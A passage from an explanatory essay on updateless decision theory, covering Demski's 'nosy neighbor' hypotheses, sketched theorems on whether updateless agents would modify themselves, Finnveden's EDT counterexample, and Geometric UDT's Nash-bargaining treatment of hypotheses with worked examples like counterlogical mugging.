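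The second column assumes that people's values also cover what happens in the other world. If they value rainbows, rainbows in either world are worth 100, so always making rainbows is worth 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. The average is 100, which is better than following the evidence. The machine therefore makes rainbows even after it has learned that people value puppies.

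Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbors", a term he credits to another researcher. People in one world could value things in a world that doesn't exist, since a person in the puppy world could run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics already contains a description of both. Someone who cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system that produces moving shapes on a grid, has values of this kind even if nobody ever runs the pattern. Beliefs can have the same effect as values, for example the belief that a being like Omega simulates the other world and creates or destroys puppies according to what it finds.

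One reader thought that always making rainbows was the right answer. If it doesn't matter in which world the rainbows or puppies appear, the machine has no reason to find out which world it is in and should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed that this follows if "half rainbows, half puppies" describes what people want. He was thinking of people who have one set of true values but don't yet know what it is. For them, a world of rainbows might be a catastrophe that the machine could have avoided.

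### Which updates are safe

Martín Soto also applied his general objection, that no rule separates safe updates from unsafe ones, to Demski's 2024 argument. Demski had suggested that an agent should update on which beliefs it endorses. Soto pointed out that which beliefs an agent endorses is one more fact about the world, and another agent could punish it for changing its behavior in response to that fact. He therefore recommended studying the situations that people and their machines are likely to meet, instead of looking for a rule that works everywhere.

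Demski answered that he was willing to assume such punishments away to get clear theoretical results, as long as the resulting theory also behaved fairly sensibly when they occurred. He thought the agent in the weekly mugging could pay a limited number of times to get some of the benefit without sacrificing too much in the world where it loses. Soto objected that this only spreads the choice over many weeks, because in any one week the agent either uses what it knows about the digit or doesn't. Demski saw no conflict, since he was concerned with repeated decisions. Soto's point limits what any theory can guarantee, but it doesn't show that every compromise is equally bad.

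### Do updateless agents want to stay as they are?

The main argument against Eventual Learning is that an updateless agent would rewrite itself to avoid it. But in 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged. In 2025, Demski and colleagues offered three such theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

Their first theorem concerns the refined version of Wei Dai's theory, in which the agent selects a whole policy at once. Some policies include self-modifying actions, which fix what the agent will do in other situations. For any policy π, let eff(π) be a policy with the same outward behavior and no self-modification. The theorem assumes that

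if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(U | π₁) = E(U | π₂).

In words, the agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it comes to do it. Any self-modifying policy π therefore has the same value as eff(π), so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance with a single calculation. They want a result in which the earlier agent trusts the later one without knowing what it will do.

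Dai's original version chooses one action at a time and has more reason to modify itself. Suppose such an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability q, pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5 × (1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. It may then get $5 when it could have had $10, and would gain by rewriting itself to press green.

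The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each of its actions. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The third theorem instead makes five narrower assumptions.

1. Each self-modification fixes exactly one other response, and cannot force further modifications.
2. Fixing a response this way is worth the same as making that response without a modification.
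3. The agent values "I will make the best choice" at least as highly as the best choice itself, even before it knows which choice that is.
4. It expects its best response in one situation to remain best when combined with its best response in another.
5. It knows what rule it uses to make decisions.

Under these assumptions, the agent can trust choices it cannot yet predict. Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption rather strong and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

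None of the three theorems determines which logical facts belong in the prior. Because a logical inductor's early beliefs are unreliable, Demski and colleagues want an agent to act as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it. They illustrate this with a wager on a biased coin, where every degree of bias is equally likely at first. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the wager, in which it will ask for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails.

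If all ten practice tosses land heads, the probability that the next toss is heads is 11/12. If Omega bases its reward on what the agent would do after seeing these ten heads, paying has an expected value of 100/12 − 110/12, a loss of about 83 cents, so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay no matter what it sees. As in the earlier wager on a hidden bit, the agent should use the evidence only if Omega holds it fixed.

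To get the same behavior for logical facts, the agent needs a counterpart to the practice tosses. Sam Eisenstat proposed treating a logical inductor's full list of prices each day as an observation. Today's price for a sentence must then equal the probability-weighted average of its possible prices tomorrow. If "the digit is even" has an equal chance of costing 90 cents or 10 cents tomorrow, it should cost 50 cents today. But an inductor can meet this requirement by being certain that its prices will never change, so the requirement alone does not make early beliefs sensible. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough for a useful theorem.

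Lukas Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a reason to doubt that agents would endorse their later selves, even with a good prior. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose, so it may have a reason to cooperate with them. Finnveden argues that if such an agent could design a successor, the successor would try to benefit the agents whose choices were correlated with the decision to create it. The successor would not cooperate with agents just because their choices were correlated with its own.

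In discussion with Demski, he extended this argument to updateless agents. When a person programs an AI system to take some action, that choice correlates mostly with the choices of other people and other evolved species. If the system faces the same choice a thousand years later as a superintelligence, its choice may correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences. The programmer therefore has a reason to fix the system's choice in advance, although the action itself may look the same.

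Demski replied that such theorems always need assumptions, and that one could assume a choice has the same correlations whether the agent makes it later or fixes it beforehand. Finnveden agreed that this would probably defeat his counterexample, but he thought it was a big assumption and would not rely on it in practice. The counterexample describes a world in which the theorems' fairness assumptions are false, so it doesn't refute them. But it does mean that an updateless agent may have a reason to rewrite itself in ordinary dealings with other agents, and not only when something punishes it for how it thinks.

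In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth questions whether consistency is the right standard. Wyeth argues that the demand for consistency can conflict with learning in extreme cases, and that updateless decision theory is one such case. One reader took Wyeth to regard updatelessness as a change an agent makes to itself to handle situations it anticipates. Such an agent would not need to start from a prior that leaves the right logical facts open, but it would pay Omega only in wagers it had anticipated.

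### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* proposes a way to stay updateless without sacrificing any one hypothesis to the others. It divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent follows a fallback policy π_b, which is what an ordinary updating agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over this fallback,

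Πᵢ [E(U | Hᵢ, π) − E(U | Hᵢ, π_b)].

This is the Nash bargaining solution, applied to hypotheses instead of people. A reader noticed that multiplying two losses gives a positive number, so one has to exclude policies that do worse than the fallback under even one hypothesis.

In the version of the puppies and rainbows case where both worlds count, the fallback policy is to follow the evidence. This policy gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would give them 200 and 0, so the formula excludes it. No other policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, and the machine can keep making what people turn out to value.

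The gains under each hypothesis can be larger if each world is better suited to what the agent would value under the other. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it values paperclips or staples, and faces the two universes in Dai's bargaining problem. The fallback yields 10^10 of each. Making staples in the paperclip universe and paperclips in the staple universe yields 10^20 of each, so the agent makes the exchange.

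The resulting policy still maximises expected value under some prior, but not necessarily the agent's own. In the puppies and rainbows example, following the evidence is among the best policies if the rainbow hypothesis has a weight of 9/19 (about 47%), because 9/19 × 100 = 10/19 × 90. Demski calls such weights the "fair" prior and the original 50/50 the "honest" one.

He argues that his proposal is better when judged by people's true values, whatever those turn out to be. This is true only compared with the fallback. If people value rainbows in both worlds, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them, and following the evidence is worth 100. The proposal protects people from a machine that ignores their values, but leaves them worse off if the machine would have guessed right.

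Bargaining also handles some lizard hypotheses but not others. If a lizard hypothesis rewards an action that is harmful on Earth, taking that action would leave the Earth hypothesis below its fallback, so the agent doesn't take it. But Demski's original lizards reward updating, which is the fallback. If Lizard World is a separate hypothesis, paying Omega on Earth would leave Lizard World below its fallback, so the agent refuses to pay.

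Hypotheses with exactly opposite values cause another difficulty. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so the only acceptable policies give both a gain of zero. The whole product is then zero, even if a policy would greatly benefit every other hypothesis. In a very broad prior, where every hypothesis has an opposite, no policy could improve on the fallback for all of them. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a large enough coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values.

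### How to divide the prior

In counterlogical mugging, the result depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. An updating agent that knows the digit refuses to pay, so the fallback is worth nothing under any hypothesis.

| Division of the prior | Gain from paying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis that leaves the digit open | +$4,950 | Pay |
| One hypothesis for each parity | +$10,000 if odd, −$100 if even | Refuse |

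With only one hypothesis, there is no bargaining, and the agent behaves like an ordinary updateless agent. If each parity has its own hypothesis, the even one can only lose by paying. A designer who uses this method no longer has to choose which logical facts to leave out of the prior, but has to choose which ones should distinguish the hypotheses. *Geometric UDT* also offers a version that weights each hypothesis by its probability. This makes the division matter less, but it would not change the result here because the even hypothesis would still lose.

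The result also depends on what the two sides are left with if they fail to agree. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes an earlier sketch in which Omega visits five times and the agent starts with $500. For each visit on which the agent would pay if the digit were even, it gains $10,000 if the digit is odd. In this sketch, failing to agree leaves both sides with nothing, so the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the even and odd cases.

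| Times the agent pays | Wealth if odd | Wealth if even | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, the kind of compromise Demski had defended against Soto. With the fallback from his later proposal, an agent that refused every time would keep its $500 in both cases. Any payment would then be a loss if the digit is even, so the agent would never pay.

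Demski has since suggested that the division should reflect the agent's uncertainty about what it cares about. An agent that wants money only in the real world would treat the parity of the digit as part of this uncertainty, and could reasonably refuse to pay. An agent that is certain it cares about both cases would pay. He had not worked out the details. He also acknowledged that updateless decision theory has the disadvantage of requiring a prior, while causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs. He considers which mathematical truths belong in that prior to be one of the main philosophical questions for the theory's supporters.
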